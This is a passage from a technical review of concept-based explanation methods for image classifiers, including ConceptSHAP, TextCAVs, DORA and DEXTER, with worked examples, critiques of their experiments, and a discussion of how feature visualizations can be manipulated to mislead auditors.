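| ACE on patches | 3.0 | 0.74 |

Only eight people judged each method, but the automatic score, which measures how well the directions separate images with and without each shape, gives the same ranking. The result is unusually clear because the answer didn't depend on anyone's opinion of what looks meaningful. However, it concerns which concepts the method found, not whether the ConceptSHAP values were right. The rules for the labels were known, so one could have calculated the true values and compared them.

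A second experiment shows that one concept can contribute more to accuracy than another while having less effect on a typical output. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts in a classifier of film reviews, with a completeness of 0.97, and added phrases typical of each concept to the end of every test review. Phrases from the first concept, such as "wasting my time with a comment but this movie", lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, where 1 is positive. Phrases from the second, milder concept lowered it only to 0.364, yet this concept had the higher ConceptSHAP value (0.306 against 0.280). Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second concept helps with weakly negative reviews, which the first fails to explain.

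The four values should add up to the completeness of 0.97, but they add up to 0.90, so at least one of the reported figures must be approximate. High completeness doesn't prove that the network uses the concepts. If a layer has n neurons, n random directions would preserve almost all the information in its activations and could score close to 1. The score is therefore informative only when there are few concepts and people can recognize them.

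### What masking assumes

Random masks can create combinations of concepts that may never occur in real images. Suppose red paint (a) and ladders (b) appear only on fire engines, and always together. On real photographs, the function min(1, a + b) then gives the same scores as a function that uses only a. With on/off masks, the total indices of a and b are 2/3 and 2/3 for the first function but 1 and 0 for the second. The difference comes entirely from masks that keep one concept and remove the other. These cases are needed to find out which concept the network uses, but the network was never trained on them, so its output there may not be meaningful.

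NMF reduces this problem because shrinking a non-negative coefficient can't produce a negative activation, whereas subtracting a direction can. Fel, Boutin and colleagues also measured how far rebuilt activations lie from the nearest real ones. For a ResNet-50, the distance was 0.29 with NMF and 0.36 with principal components. But they rebuilt the activations with every concept in place, so these distances don't measure how unusual the activations become when a concept is masked.

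Importance scores also depend on the value that replaces a removed concept. CRAFT uses zero. If a removed concept took an average value of 0.5 instead, removing both the red paint and the ladder would leave a score of min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and both Shapley values would fall from 0.5 to 0. Both results are valid, because the zero baseline compares the photograph with an image that has neither concept, while the 0.5 baseline compares it with an average image. A report of importance scores should therefore state the baseline.

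The rebuilt activations also differ from the original ones before any masking. Fel, Boutin and colleagues report relative errors for NMF of 0.57 in the ResNet-50 and 0.75 in MobileNetV2, where 0 would be a perfect reconstruction. Anything the network uses outside the extracted concepts gets no score. Sobol indices don't reveal this omission, though measuring completeness would.

Finally, the concepts depend on which crops are chosen. Fel and colleagues select images by the network's prediction, because using only correctly classified images could hide biases and failures. But if every fire engine in the collection has a ladder, NMF may merge the ladder and the red paint into one concept, and masking can't separate them afterwards. The mix of images also affects the ranking. Masking a concept does nothing in an image that doesn't contain it, so a rare but decisive cue gets a low average score.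 Fel, Boutin and colleagues found that NMF gives fairly stable concepts across subsets of ImageNet, but all those subsets came from the same collection.

### The case for keeping gradients

The gradient in the fire engine example is zero because it is taken at a single point. Integrated gradients, a method for attribution maps, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, then multiplies it by the change in the input. If a and b rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for each is 1 until both reach 0.5, where the score hits its cap, and 0 after that. The average is 0.5, the same as the Shapley value. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that concept sensitivities can also use gradients averaged from a baseline.

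Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared eight such measures, some based on gradients and some on masking. In the penultimate layer, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so each concept contributes separately and these contributions cannot saturate. They proved that four measures are optimal there according to deletion, insertion and a correlation test: two that use gradients (integrated gradients and gradient times input) and two that use masking (occlusion and RISE). They chose integrated gradients for the rest of the paper, although Fel had introduced Sobol indices for concepts in *CRAFT*.

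Sobol indices are not among the four. If three concepts contribute 3, 1 and −4 to the score, their variances under random masks are proportional to 9, 1 and 16. The Sobol ranking puts the third concept first, although removing it raises the score. So CRAFT's advantage over TCAV in deletion tests is not an advantage over gradients in general.

Gradients also take less computation. With 25 concepts and 32 sets of masks, estimating the total indices takes 32 × 26 = 832 runs through the upper layers for each image, while gradient times input needs one forward and one backward pass. The difference hardly matters in the penultimate layer, where a run is a single multiplication, but it grows in earlier layers, where there are also more non-linear interactions for masking to detect.

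Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep gradients but drop TCAV's assumption that a concept is a straight direction. They retrain part of a copy of the network to predict the concept and use the gradients of both networks. If f is the class score and g the predicted concept, the importance is

(∇g · ∇f) / ‖∇g‖².

This measure is the change in the class score per unit change in the concept, for the smallest change in the activations that changes the concept by that amount. For example, with one activation x, a concept g = x² and a score f = 3x², the derivatives of g and f at x = 2 are 4 and 12. The result is 4 × 12 / 4² = 3, which is correct because the score is three times the concept.

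On an artificial problem with curved concepts, Concept Gradient had a mean squared error of 0.0036, compared with 0.035 for the best CAV. In photographs of birds, Bai and colleagues checked how many of the attributes labelled as present were among the 30 that each method ranked highest. Concept Gradient found 98% with all three networks, and TCAV found 61–73%. This second test rewards a method for detecting attributes that are present, even those that the network doesn't use to classify the bird, which may include eye colour.

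Concept Gradient also requires concept labels and additional training, and it doesn't solve saturation. In the fire engine example, ∇f is zero at a = b = 1, so the method gives both concepts an importance of zero however well g describes them.

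## Concept directions made from text instead of example images

TCAV and Concept Gradient need images that show the concept, which someone has to collect or label. It is much easier to write a phrase. CLIP's text encoder turns any phrase into a vector, but that vector lies in CLIP's own space, not in a layer of the classifier we want to explain. A linear map fitted once on unlabelled images can connect the two spaces. Each new concept then requires only one pass through the text encoder. At the classifier's last layer, measuring how much a class depends on the concept requires no gradients or inputs.

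### Linear maps between a classifier and CLIP

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a linear map can predict CLIP's vector for an image surprisingly well from another network's activations for the same image. If a(x) stands for the classifier's activations and c(x) for CLIP's image vector, they choose a matrix **A** and a shift **b** that minimize

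(1/N) Σ ‖**A** a(x) + **b** − c(x)‖²

over ImageNet's training images. Both networks stay fixed, and the fit uses no labels. They allow only linear maps because a more flexible one might change the meaning of what it translates.

The shorter workshop version, *Text2Concept*, gives the method its name. To look for a concept like "red food", the user puts the phrase into templates such as "a photo of red food" and averages the resulting text vectors. The cosine similarity between this average and an image's mapped activations indicates how well the concept fits the image.

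Moayeri and colleagues tested the map by having networks assign each image to the class whose name had the most similar text vector. Transformers trained on ImageNet without labels sorted its images into 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores, with 85% accuracy. With a ResNet-50, similarities to the names of 28 attributes predicted which attributes appeared in another set of photographs, with an AUC of 0.8. These results show that the map preserves the meaning of words, but a high similarity means only that an image contains a concept. The classifier may not use it.

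To measure use, one needs a direction in the classifier's own layer. Moayeri and colleagues also tried fitting a map from CLIP to the classifier and sending the text through it, but found this less effective. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, nevertheless build on this reversed map. They fit two linear maps together: h, from CLIP to the classifier, and g, from the classifier to CLIP. For an image with CLIP vector c and activations a, and a text with CLIP vector t, the two losses are

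reconstruction = ‖h(c) − a‖² + ‖g(a) − c‖²

cycle = ‖h(g(a)) − a‖ + ‖g(h(c)) − c‖ + ‖g(h(t)) − t‖.

An image classifier has no activations for text, so h(t) can't be compared with a target directly. The last term only requires that a text vector be recovered after it is mapped to the classifier's space and back. Once the maps are learned, the CAV for a phrase is v = h(t).

In *Zoom-shot*, Shipard, Wiliem and colleagues (2024) had used similar losses to let ordinary networks classify images by name. Adding the cycle loss to the reconstruction loss raised the average accuracy of MobileNetV3, a small network, from 23.9% to 28.4% across nine image collections.

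Their results also suggest that text loses information when it is mapped into a classifier's space. Average accuracy for a ResNet18 was 32.9% when they mapped images into CLIP's space, but 23.6% when they mapped text into the ResNet18's space. For DINOv2, a much stronger network, it was 50.9% and 48.6%. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the reversed map is weaker because CLIP's vectors have fewer dimensions than most networks' activations. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ResNet18 lost far more accuracy than DINOv2, even though its activations have 512 dimensions, the same as CLIP's vectors, and DINOv2's have 768. Shipard and colleagues attribute the weakness to the modality gap, because a map fitted mainly on image vectors may not suit text vectors, which lie in a different part of CLIP's space.

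### Why the last layer needs neither gradients nor inputs

Let a be the activations of the penultimate layer, and suppose that only a linear layer follows. The score of a class with weights w and constant β is s(a) = w·a + β. Moving the activations by a step ε along a concept direction v changes the score by

s(a + εv) − s(a) = w·(a + εv) − w·a = ε(w·v).

Dividing by ε gives the sensitivity, w·v. The activations cancel, so the sensitivity is the same for every image and exact for steps of any size. The gradient is w, which anyone with the weights can read directly. Nicolson and colleagues still compute the gradient, using an array of zeros as input, but they note that the choice of input is arbitrary.

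For example, suppose CLIP's vectors have two dimensions and the classifier's penultimate layer has three neurons. The map h sends (t₁, t₂) to (2t₁, t₂, t₁ − t₂), and the class "collapsed lung" has weights w = (2, 1, −1).

| Phrase | CLIP's text vector t | Direction v = h(t) | Sensitivity w·v |
|---|---|---|---|
| "breathing tube" | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 0.8, −0.2) | 2.4 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 3.4 |
| "airless lung" | (0.8, −0.6) | (1.6, −0.6, 1.4) | 3.2 − 0.6 − 1.4 = 1.2 |

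This classifier responds more to tubes than to the condition it is meant to detect. Adding the direction for "breathing tube" raises the score by 3.4 for two very different X-rays, from 0 to 3.4 with the activations (1, 0, 2) and from 12 to 15.4 with (5, 3, 1).

The order of the concepts is more informative than the sign of w·v. If h includes a constant shift, as linear layers usually do, the shift adds the same amount to the sensitivity for every phrase. Any component that all text vectors share because of the modality gap does the same. These additions can turn a negative value positive without changing which concepts rank highest for a class, so a positive w·v doesn't show that a concept supports the class.

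At earlier layers, the activations no longer cancel out. Suppose the score depends on two neurons of an earlier layer through

s = 2 max(0, a₁ − 1) − a₂,

and the concept direction is (0.6, 0.8). For an image with the activations (3, 1), the gradient is (2, −1) and the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. For an image with (0.5, 1), the first term is switched off, so the gradient is (0, −1) and the sensitivity is −0.8. The concept raises one score and lowers the other, and no single number describes both. The user has to choose some images and compute gradients for each of them, as in TCAV, or shift the activations and rerun the remaining layers. An array of zeros would no longer do, because it would give only the answer for a blank image.

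Nicolson and colleagues used the penultimate layer in all their experiments and left other layers to future work. Even at that layer, w·v only describes what would happen if the activations moved along v. We can't tell from the weights whether the concept appears in real images often enough to matter.

Class weights can also be mapped in the opposite direction, from the classifier to CLIP. Moayeri and colleagues applied their map to the weight vectors of ImageNet classes and had GPT-2 produce one word for each. Online workers judged 92–95% of the words relevant to pictures of the class, depending on the network. The test is lenient because "dog" would pass for any of ImageNet's many dog breeds.

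### TextCAVs on photographs and chest X-rays

Nicolson and colleagues first applied TextCAVs to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, fitting the maps on 20% of the training images. A language model supplied the candidate concepts by listing parts, surroundings and broader categories for each class. The top concepts included "green frog" and "boreal toad" for the class "bullfrog", and "howler monkey" and "macaque" for "orangutan".

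Every concept in these explanations relates to its class, so Nicolson and colleagues consider the explanations reliable. But a method that used only the meanings of the class names, and no information about the network, could produce similar lists. Better evidence comes from a competition to find trojans, which are faults the organizers had planted in image classifiers, because the right answers were known. TextCAVs came third, and its users identified all four of the secret trojans.

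The experiment on chest X-rays also had a known answer. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect four conditions, or none of them, in MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays with radiologists' reports. They then biased the data by removing every patient with atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, and trained a second model on the rest.

Nicolson and colleagues used BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, as the text encoder. The concepts were 5,000 random sentences from the reports. They ranked these sentences for each class by w·v and checked what the top 50 were about.

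| | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for atelectasis that relate to atelectasis | 28 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Top sentences for atelectasis that refer to support devices | 13 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Relevant top sentences for the other four classes, average | 90% | 87% |
| AUC for atelectasis on the ordinary test images | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The explanations changed greatly for the manipulated class and very little for the others. The biased model's AUC for atelectasis rose to 0.81 on test images with the same bias, which is independent evidence that it relied on devices. So once the maps were in place, TextCAVs detected the shortcut using only sentences and weights.

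This was an extreme bias in a single class, and Nicolson and colleagues rated the sentences themselves. They also don't say whether the maps for the biased model were fitted on the full training set or the reduced one. In the reduced set, atelectasis is associated with devices in the X-rays, so part of the change could have come from the maps. Fitting both models' maps on the full set would rule this out.

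The 13 device sentences for the standard model are harder to interpret. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that irrelevant concepts may appear because the model really responds to them, the maps are inaccurate, or the gradients are noisy. Noisy gradients seem unlikely here, because the gradient at this layer is a fixed set of weights. The sentences themselves may also be a cause, since many contain several concepts. For example, one of the standard model's top five sentences for atelectasis describes both a newly placed catheter and a partly collapsed lung.

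The method also can't find a shortcut that radiologists never mention in their reports. They probably don't write about a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray, so the method would have missed a model's reliance on that mark.

### How the alignment images and CLIP shape a direction

TextCAVs needs no examples of a concept, but its maps still depend on the images used to fit them. Shipard and colleagues tested this dependence by fitting the map from a network to CLIP first on ImageNet and then on unlabelled training images from each test collection. The table gives DINOv2's accuracy at classifying images by name.

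| Test images | Map fitted on ImageNet | Map fitted on the collection's own images | CLIP itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 5.3% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Flowers | 25.3% | 74.9% | 71.2% |
| Birds | 29.3% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Pets | 87.0% | 90.4% | 89.7% |
| Herbarium-19 (plant species) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The network and the text encoder were the same in both cases, so the large improvement for cars came from the alignment images. Shipard and colleagues plotted the collections in CLIP's space and found ImageNet images scattered among the pets and birds, but only a handful among the cars. The number of images mattered less. With the same number of training steps, MobileNetV3 averaged 27.8% using 1% of ImageNet and 29.1% using 20%. But matching images also improved MobileNetV3 by less than one percentage point on average, so their benefit depends on the network.

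This experiment measured classification accuracy, and it mapped images into CLIP's space rather than mapping text into the classifier's space. Neither Shipard and colleagues nor Nicolson and colleagues refitted the maps on different images to see whether a class's top concepts changed, so TextCAVs still lacks a test like the comparison of ADE20K and Pascal.

The earlier example shows how such a change could happen. Suppose the second CLIP coordinate is zero for every alignment image. The images then provide no information about how the neurons respond to that coordinate. The map (2t₁, t₂, t₁ − t₂) fits them perfectly, but so does (2t₁, −t₂, t₁ + t₂). Each map has a g that recovers the text after the round trip, so both losses are the same for the two maps. The sensitivities for "breathing tube" and "airless lung" are 3.4 and 1.2 with the first map, but 0.2 and 3.6 with the second. The ranking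 reverses even though the classifier, the phrases and the quality of the fit are the same.

CLIP's training also limits what a phrase can represent. Herbarium-19 contains 683 species from one family of flowering plants, and CLIP identified them no better than chance. Refitting the map on herbarium images didn't noticeably help any of the networks. Shipard and colleagues attribute this to the names, which don't contain enough detail to tell the species apart. TextCAVs would still return a direction and a sensitivity for each name, and nothing in the output would show that they mean little. Checking whether CLIP recognizes a concept requires a few labelled images of it, although the method was meant to remove the need for them.

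A poor result can mean that the network hasn't learned the concept or that CLIP's text vector for it is poor. Moayeri and colleagues found that most ImageNet networks were barely better than chance at recognizing digits by name, and suggested that these networks have not learned what distinguishes digits. But CLIP also did poorly on handwritten digits, so its text vectors may be part of the problem. Most of the networks beat CLIP at naming colours, even though the text vectors came from CLIP, which shows that CLIP's image and text encoders can differ in quality.

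### Later methods and what they still need

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, train a separate vector for each concept instead of a map. CLIP scores a set of probe images against the phrase, and the method adjusts v until its cosine similarities with the classifier's activations match CLIP's scores:

loss = (1/N) Σ (cos(v, a(x)) − cos(t, c(x)))².

The two kinds of cosine have different averages and spreads, so Huang and colleagues rescale CLIP's scores first. They measured how accurately each method's vectors separated images with and without a concept, using 468 concepts from Broden. For a ResNet18, ordinary CAVs scored 68.9%, Text2Concept 70.0%, and LG-CAV 77.5%. Without the rescaling and two smaller refinements, LG-CAV scored 67.2%.

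LG-CAV can work without labelled images, but this comparison gave it ten positive and ten negative examples per concept. It used these examples to train the vector and to weight the probe images, so the result doesn't show how good a vector made from text alone would be. The method also needs CLIP and about 1,000 unlabelled images per concept. Huang and colleagues got better vectors from the images with the highest and lowest CLIP scores than from random ones, so the choice of images still affects the direction.

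*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a related method. A vision-language model labels a few hundred probe images, and a regression on the labels produces the CAVs. The method then uses gradients to measure each concept's importance.

In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) replace CLIP with an encoder trained only on text. They train a small network to map a classifier's activations into the encoder's space, so that the similarities between the mapped activations and the class names reproduce the classifier's output probabilities. The user can then compare an image with any word. The method requires unlabelled images, the class names and the text encoder, but no gradients of the classifier.

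Sammani and colleagues turn the word scores back into predictions by weighting each word according to its similarity to the class name. For a ResNet-50, this gives 73.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the original model. The weights come entirely from the text encoder, so they are the same for every ImageNet classifier. The weight of "claws" for "scorpion" reflects how the encoder relates the two words, and only the score for "claws" in a given image depends on the classifier. With 20,000 words, the high accuracy is also weak evidence that the concepts are right, for the same reason that high completeness means little when there are many concepts.

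Text2Concept describes whatever is prominent in an image. For a photograph that a classifier labelled "cat", it returned "cushions". *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) addresses this problem with TEXTER, a method that uses gradients to find the neurons that contributed most to the prediction, generates an image that activates them strongly, and sends that image through Text2Concept's map. For the cat photograph, TEXTER returned "whisker spots". For transformers, it first needs a sparse autoencoder to separate the features.

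TEXTER has the most requirements of these methods. It needs gradients, images to fit the map and the autoencoder, CLIP, and two more models that suggest descriptions. In the main comparison, its descriptions matched the generated images better than Text2Concept's did. For a ResNet-50, the CLIP similarity was 0.227 for TEXTER, 0.207 for Text2Concept and 0.205 for random descriptions. The comparison favours TEXTER, because Yamauchi and colleagues chose its descriptions to fit those same generated images, while Text2Concept used only the original photographs.

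## Images generated to excite a neuron or a class

TEXTER generates an image as one step of a longer procedure that still needs photographs, but other methods rely on generated images alone. A user who can compute a network's gradients can start with random noise and repeatedly change it to make a neuron more active. This eventually produces a picture of something the neuron responds to, without any collected images. But these pictures can be hard to interpret, and a network may process them differently from photographs. DEXTER and ProDG therefore use a pretrained image generator to keep the pictures realistic, which makes the explanation depend on what the generator can produce.

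### Activation maximization

Activation maximization looks for the input x that gives a neuron its highest activation f(x):

x* = argmax f(x).

At each step, the method computes how the activation changes with each pixel and adjusts the pixel values slightly to raise the activation. Feature Textualization does the same with BERT's input vectors.

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the neuron's activation is 3x₁ + 4x₂. To stop the pixels from growing without limit, the method rescales the image to length 1 after every step. The starting image (1, 0) has an activation of 3, and the gradient is (3, 4). Adding 0.1 times the gradient gives (1.3, 0.4), which is rescaled to (0.96, 0.29) and has an activation of 4.0. Further steps bring the image closer to (0.6, 0.8), which is proportional to the neuron's weights and has an activation of 5. In a deep network, the gradient changes at every step,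 and different starting noise can lead to different pictures.

Changing pixels freely to excite a neuron or a class tends to produce an image close to noise. Feature Visualization, a widely used method from 2017, reduces this noise by adjusting the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels. It also shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, which favours patterns that survive such changes.

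Generated images can reveal concepts that a probe dataset lacks. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron in a version of CLIP that responds to Star Wars. The generated image makes this recognizable, but ImageNet contains no Star Wars pictures, so the ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most suggest something else. CLIP's developers haven't released its training images, so researchers can't search those instead.

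### DORA

DORA uses generated images to compare neurons with each other. Most neurons in a late layer detect objects or their parts, so a neuron that detects an artefact, such as a watermark, should stand out. The method has four steps:

1. Generate a few images for each neuron in a layer by activation maximization.
2. Run all the images through the network and record how strongly each neuron responds to its own images and to those of other neurons.
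3. Use these responses to calculate a distance between every two neurons.
4. Run an outlier detector to find neurons that are unusually isolated, and look at their images.

Suppose neuron A's images activate A at 4 and B at 3, on average, while B's images activate A at 3 and B at 4. The two vectors of responses are r = (4, 3) and s = (3, 4), and the distance is

d = √((1 − cos(r, s)) / 2).

The cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, so the distance is 0.14. If neither neuron responded to the other's images, the vectors would be perpendicular and the distance would be 0.71. A layer-wise version of the distance uses the responses of every neuron in the layer instead of just these two.

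Bykov and colleagues tested the distance on a network trained to recognize 200 classes of photographs and ten handwritten digits. They checked whether outlier detectors could pick out the ten output neurons for digits. The pairwise distance had an average AUC of 0.89 across five detectors with generated images and 0.90 with real ones. Correlating the neurons' activations on real images gave 0.80. The layer-wise version with generated images averaged 0.76, though it scored 0.87 with the detector that the team then used to search for artefacts. The test was fairly easy because white digits on black look very unlike photographs.

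DORA flagged neuron 154 as an outlier in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, and the images generated for it contained patterns resembling Chinese characters. To check whether the neuron responds to such characters, Bykov and colleagues added random ones to photographs. The neuron's activation separated these from the unmarked originals with an AUC of 0.94. It is apparently the same neuron that INVERT labeled "African chameleon" until its probe dataset included Chinese text. With DORA, unlike INVERT, researchers can find signs that a neuron responds to watermarks without using any photographs, though they still need some to confirm it.

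The team found similar detectors in two other networks. One of them, neuron 427 in a DenseNet121, responds to Latin text, but the outlier detector flagged it only when they raised the share of flagged neurons from 1% to 3.5%. After they retrained the whole network on chest X-rays, the neuron's AUC for detecting text fell only from 0.84 to 0.81, so an artefact detector can persist in a network adapted for medical use.

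Many outliers are not artefacts. Of six neurons flagged in CLIP, one detected white backgrounds, while the others seemed to detect rare but natural concepts. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that an artefact that affects many neurons may go unnoticed, because those neurons would no longer be unusual.

A later medical application had both problems. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) applied DORA to a network that detects melanoma and found outlying neurons for rulers and white hair. Rulers often appear beside malignant moles in the training photographs, so a network may learn to treat them as a sign of cancer. They describe their inputs with DORA's term for real images, so they probably didn't use the version without data. In other experiments, they found that dominant artefacts, such as a timestamp they had added to images of the digestive tract, may not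 clearly stand out as outliers. They recommend that medical experts inspect any outliers, since some reflect valid behaviour that the network rarely uses.

### When generated images misrepresent a neuron

DORA assumes that an image generated for a neuron reveals how the neuron responds to real images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) challenge this assumption in *Don't trust your eyes*. They built networks whose generated images, called feature visualizations, are unrelated to how a neuron responds to photographs.

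One of their constructions combines a neuron that responds to feathers with one that responds to doughnuts. Let F and D be the activations of these two neurons. A small added classifier outputs E = 1 for photographs and E = 0 for feature visualizations, and k is a large number. A new neuron, A, computes

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)).

Suppose k = 100, and a photograph of a feather gives F = 8 and D = 1. Since E = 1 for a photograph, the first term, for doughnuts, is max(0, 1 − 100) = 0 and the second is 8, so A = 8. For a feature visualization, E = 0 and only the first term remains. Activation maximization will therefore produce images of doughnuts, even though the neuron responds only to feathers when it is shown photographs. The added classifier can easily distinguish feature visualizations from photographs because the search starts from noise and never produces anything that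 looks like a photograph.

Geirhos and colleagues put such a circuit on every output neuron of an InceptionV1. They could make a neuron's visualization look like another neuron's or like the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they used a different method that needs no classifier, adding units that stay inactive for photographs and turn on only at the much higher activations that feature visualizations reach. All 512 neurons in one layer then produced nearly identical visualizations, and accuracy didn't change.

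Both tricks require someone to alter the network. A company might do this to hide something from an auditor, but Geirhos and colleagues concede that this may rarely be plausible. More importantly, they argue that a good visualization of "cat" should activate much the same neurons throughout the network as photographs of cats do, and they report that in standard networks, feature visualizations activate largely different neurons from photographs. They also prove that nobody can guarantee that a network's feature visualizations are reliable without knowing something else about the network.

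The proof rules out a guarantee, but most visualizations of trained networks could still be informative. Geirhos and colleagues call feature visualizations a useful tool and hope for more reliable versions. DORA's results provide a partial reply. The pictures for neuron 154 led to a correct prediction about photographs with added characters. In the output layer of a ResNet18, the distances between neurons were similar whether the team used generated or real images, even though the generated ones looked very unnatural. But the team confirmed only neurons whose pictures people could interpret, so these successes don't show how often a picture misleads.

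The safest response is to test every hypothesis on real images, as the DORA team did with watermarks. Without real images, a user can at least keep the generated ones close to photographs. Silent units should be less effective against realistic images, which are less likely to produce extreme activations. A manipulator could still interfere by training an added classifier to recognize the image generator's output.

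### DEXTER

DEXTER restricts the search to images that Stable Diffusion draws from a short phrase. Unlike CoSy, which only tests existing names, DEXTER searches for the words itself. Carnemolla and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Take a template such as "a picture of a … with … and …", and put a soft prompt in front of it. The soft prompt is a vector of 768 adjustable numbers that influences how BERT fills the gaps.
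2. BERT scores every token in its vocabulary for each gap. A function called the Gumbel-softmax picks one token per gap while still allowing gradients to pass.
3. CLIP's text encoder turns the phrase into vectors, and Stable Diffusion draws an image from them.
4. The classifier processes the image. If it gives the target class a probability of p, the loss is −log p. For a hidden neuron, the loss is minus the activation.
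5. Gradients flow back through all four models to the soft prompt, which is the only thing that changes.

The gradient is very weak by the time it reaches the soft prompt. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore keep track of the word that has worked best in each gap, judged by its average loss, and also train the soft prompt to make BERT predict that word. If sᵢ is BERT's probability for the best word in gap i, the full loss is

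loss = −log p − Σ log sᵢ.

With this addition, the classifier assigned 75% of the images generated from the final phrases to the target class, compared with 12% without it. The search takes about ten minutes per class on powerful hardware.

To explain a class in writing, DEXTER generates 50 images that the classifier assigns to it. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, describes each image in a sentence. A second instance uses these descriptions to write a report on what the classifier seems to look for and whether the class is biased.

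### Core and spurious features

Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER's phrases on 30 classes from SalientImageNet, an annotated part of ImageNet. For each class, annotators had judged whether the five most important neurons in the penultimate layer respond to the object itself (core features) or to something that merely accompanies it (spurious features). All five were spurious for 15 of the classes, including "dog sled", where none of the neurons responded to a sled. All five were core for the other 15.

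The table shows how many of 100 generated images the classifier assigned to the target class, with the standard deviation across classes.

| Source of the phrase | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43.1 ± 38.9 | 86.4 ± 23.8 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 ± 40.8 | 78.5 ± 34.0 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 ± 31.2 | 87.9 ± 15.1 |

DEXTER had almost no advantage over the class name for core features, but it led by 20 points for spurious ones. This makes sense if the classifier relies on an object's usual surroundings, which the class name alone may not produce. However, with 15 classes and such large spreads, the lead is only about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two sets of scores as independent.

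The appendices allow a more informative, class-by-class comparison of the methods for eight classes, four of them with spurious features. DEXTER scored much higher than the class name for "miniskirt" (97 against 19) and "ski" (79 against 56), but lower for "volleyball" (55 against 66). Both scored 100 for "patio". So a few classes may account for much of the average gain.

The score also measures only whether the classifier recognizes the class, not whether the images contain the spurious feature. DEXTER's search maximizes the classifier's output for that class, so its phrases have a built-in advantage over those written without access to the classifier.

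Carnemolla and colleagues also tested whether the written reports name things that matter to the classifier. They added visual cues from each report to the class name and generated new images. The average score rose from 64.7 to 81.1. It increased for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three. One of those three was "rifle", where the cues included people in dark clothing.

This improvement may come from the classifier's reliance on context or from Stable Diffusion drawing the right object more often. The score for "puck" rose from 0 to 79 when the phrase also mentioned ice hockey. The classifier may rely on the rink and the players, but Stable Diffusion may also have failed to draw a hockey puck until the phrase specified the kind of puck. "Space bar" is stronger evidence that the classifier relies on context. Its score rose from 6 to 57 when the phrase included grid layouts,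 framed artworks and black-and-white imagery. These cues would be unlikely to help Stable Diffusion draw a keyboard, so the classifier probably responds to some such pattern.

### The user study and the FairFaces reports

Carnemolla and colleagues also recruited 100 online workers and showed each of them 15 generated images. Beside each image was a photograph with a heatmap marking the region that mattered to a neuron. The images came from DEXTER or DiffExplainer, an earlier method that directly adjusts the vectors given to the image generator instead of choosing words. Workers stated what, if anything, the image had in common with the marked region.

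Workers more often chose conceptual similarities, such as meaning or context, for DEXTER's images, and perceptual ones, such as shape or colour, for DiffExplainer's. They also answered "none" less often for DEXTER. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but the test treats all answers as independent even though each worker gave 15. The study doesn't show whether either kind of image helps people predict what the classifier will do.

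In the second part, the workers rated DEXTER's reports on a classifier with a known bias. Carnemolla and colleagues used FairFaces, a collection of over 100,000 face photographs, to train two networks to distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. They trained one on balanced data and the other on data in which men were overrepresented among the younger people and women among the older ones.

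All four reports, one per class for each network, correctly said whether the class was biased. Both networks used the same image generator, so the generator's tendencies can't easily explain the difference between them. But four reports are a very small sample, and the two that found bias also mentioned biases that nobody had planted, such as a preference for certain skin tones. The instructions for describing the images may have encouraged this, because they asked for a person's ethnic features and age but not explicitly for gender.

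The workers' average ratings for the four reports ranged from 3.9 to 4.2 out of 5. These ratings are hard to interpret because the workers knew from the question whether the network was biased, so a report that agreed had an advantage. Carnemolla and colleagues also produced reports from training photographs and found them very similar to the ones based on generated images (0.90 on average). But all the reports followed the same outline and discussed the same subject, so even a wrong report might have scored highly. The similarity between the reports on the biased network and those on the balanced one would have been a useful baseline.

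### Waterbirds and CelebA

Waterbirds and CelebA are standard datasets for studying spurious features. In Waterbirds, a classifier has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, but some have the opposite background. CelebA contains over 200,000 photographs of faces. The usual task is to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men.

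Average accuracy can hide a reliance on such cues. If 95% of birds had the usual background, a classifier that used only the background would be right 95% of the time but wrong for every bird on an unusual background. Researchers therefore divide the images into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and report the lowest group accuracy. Gentile and colleagues also used Waterbirds to test SITH.

Carnemolla and colleagues ran DEXTER four times for each class, with a single gap in the template, and excluded words found in earlier runs. On Waterbirds, DEXTER found "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. None of these words refers to a bird, which strongly suggests that the classifier relied on the background. For blond hair in CelebA, the words were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

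This step requires no collected images, but correcting the bias does. The team used CLIP to compare the words with the images in the dataset. If a photograph of a landbird matched the words for waterbirds better than those for landbirds, they put it in the group with the unusual background. They then trained a new classifier on the dataset with distributionally robust optimization (DRO), a method meant to make the classifier do well on every group rather than on average.

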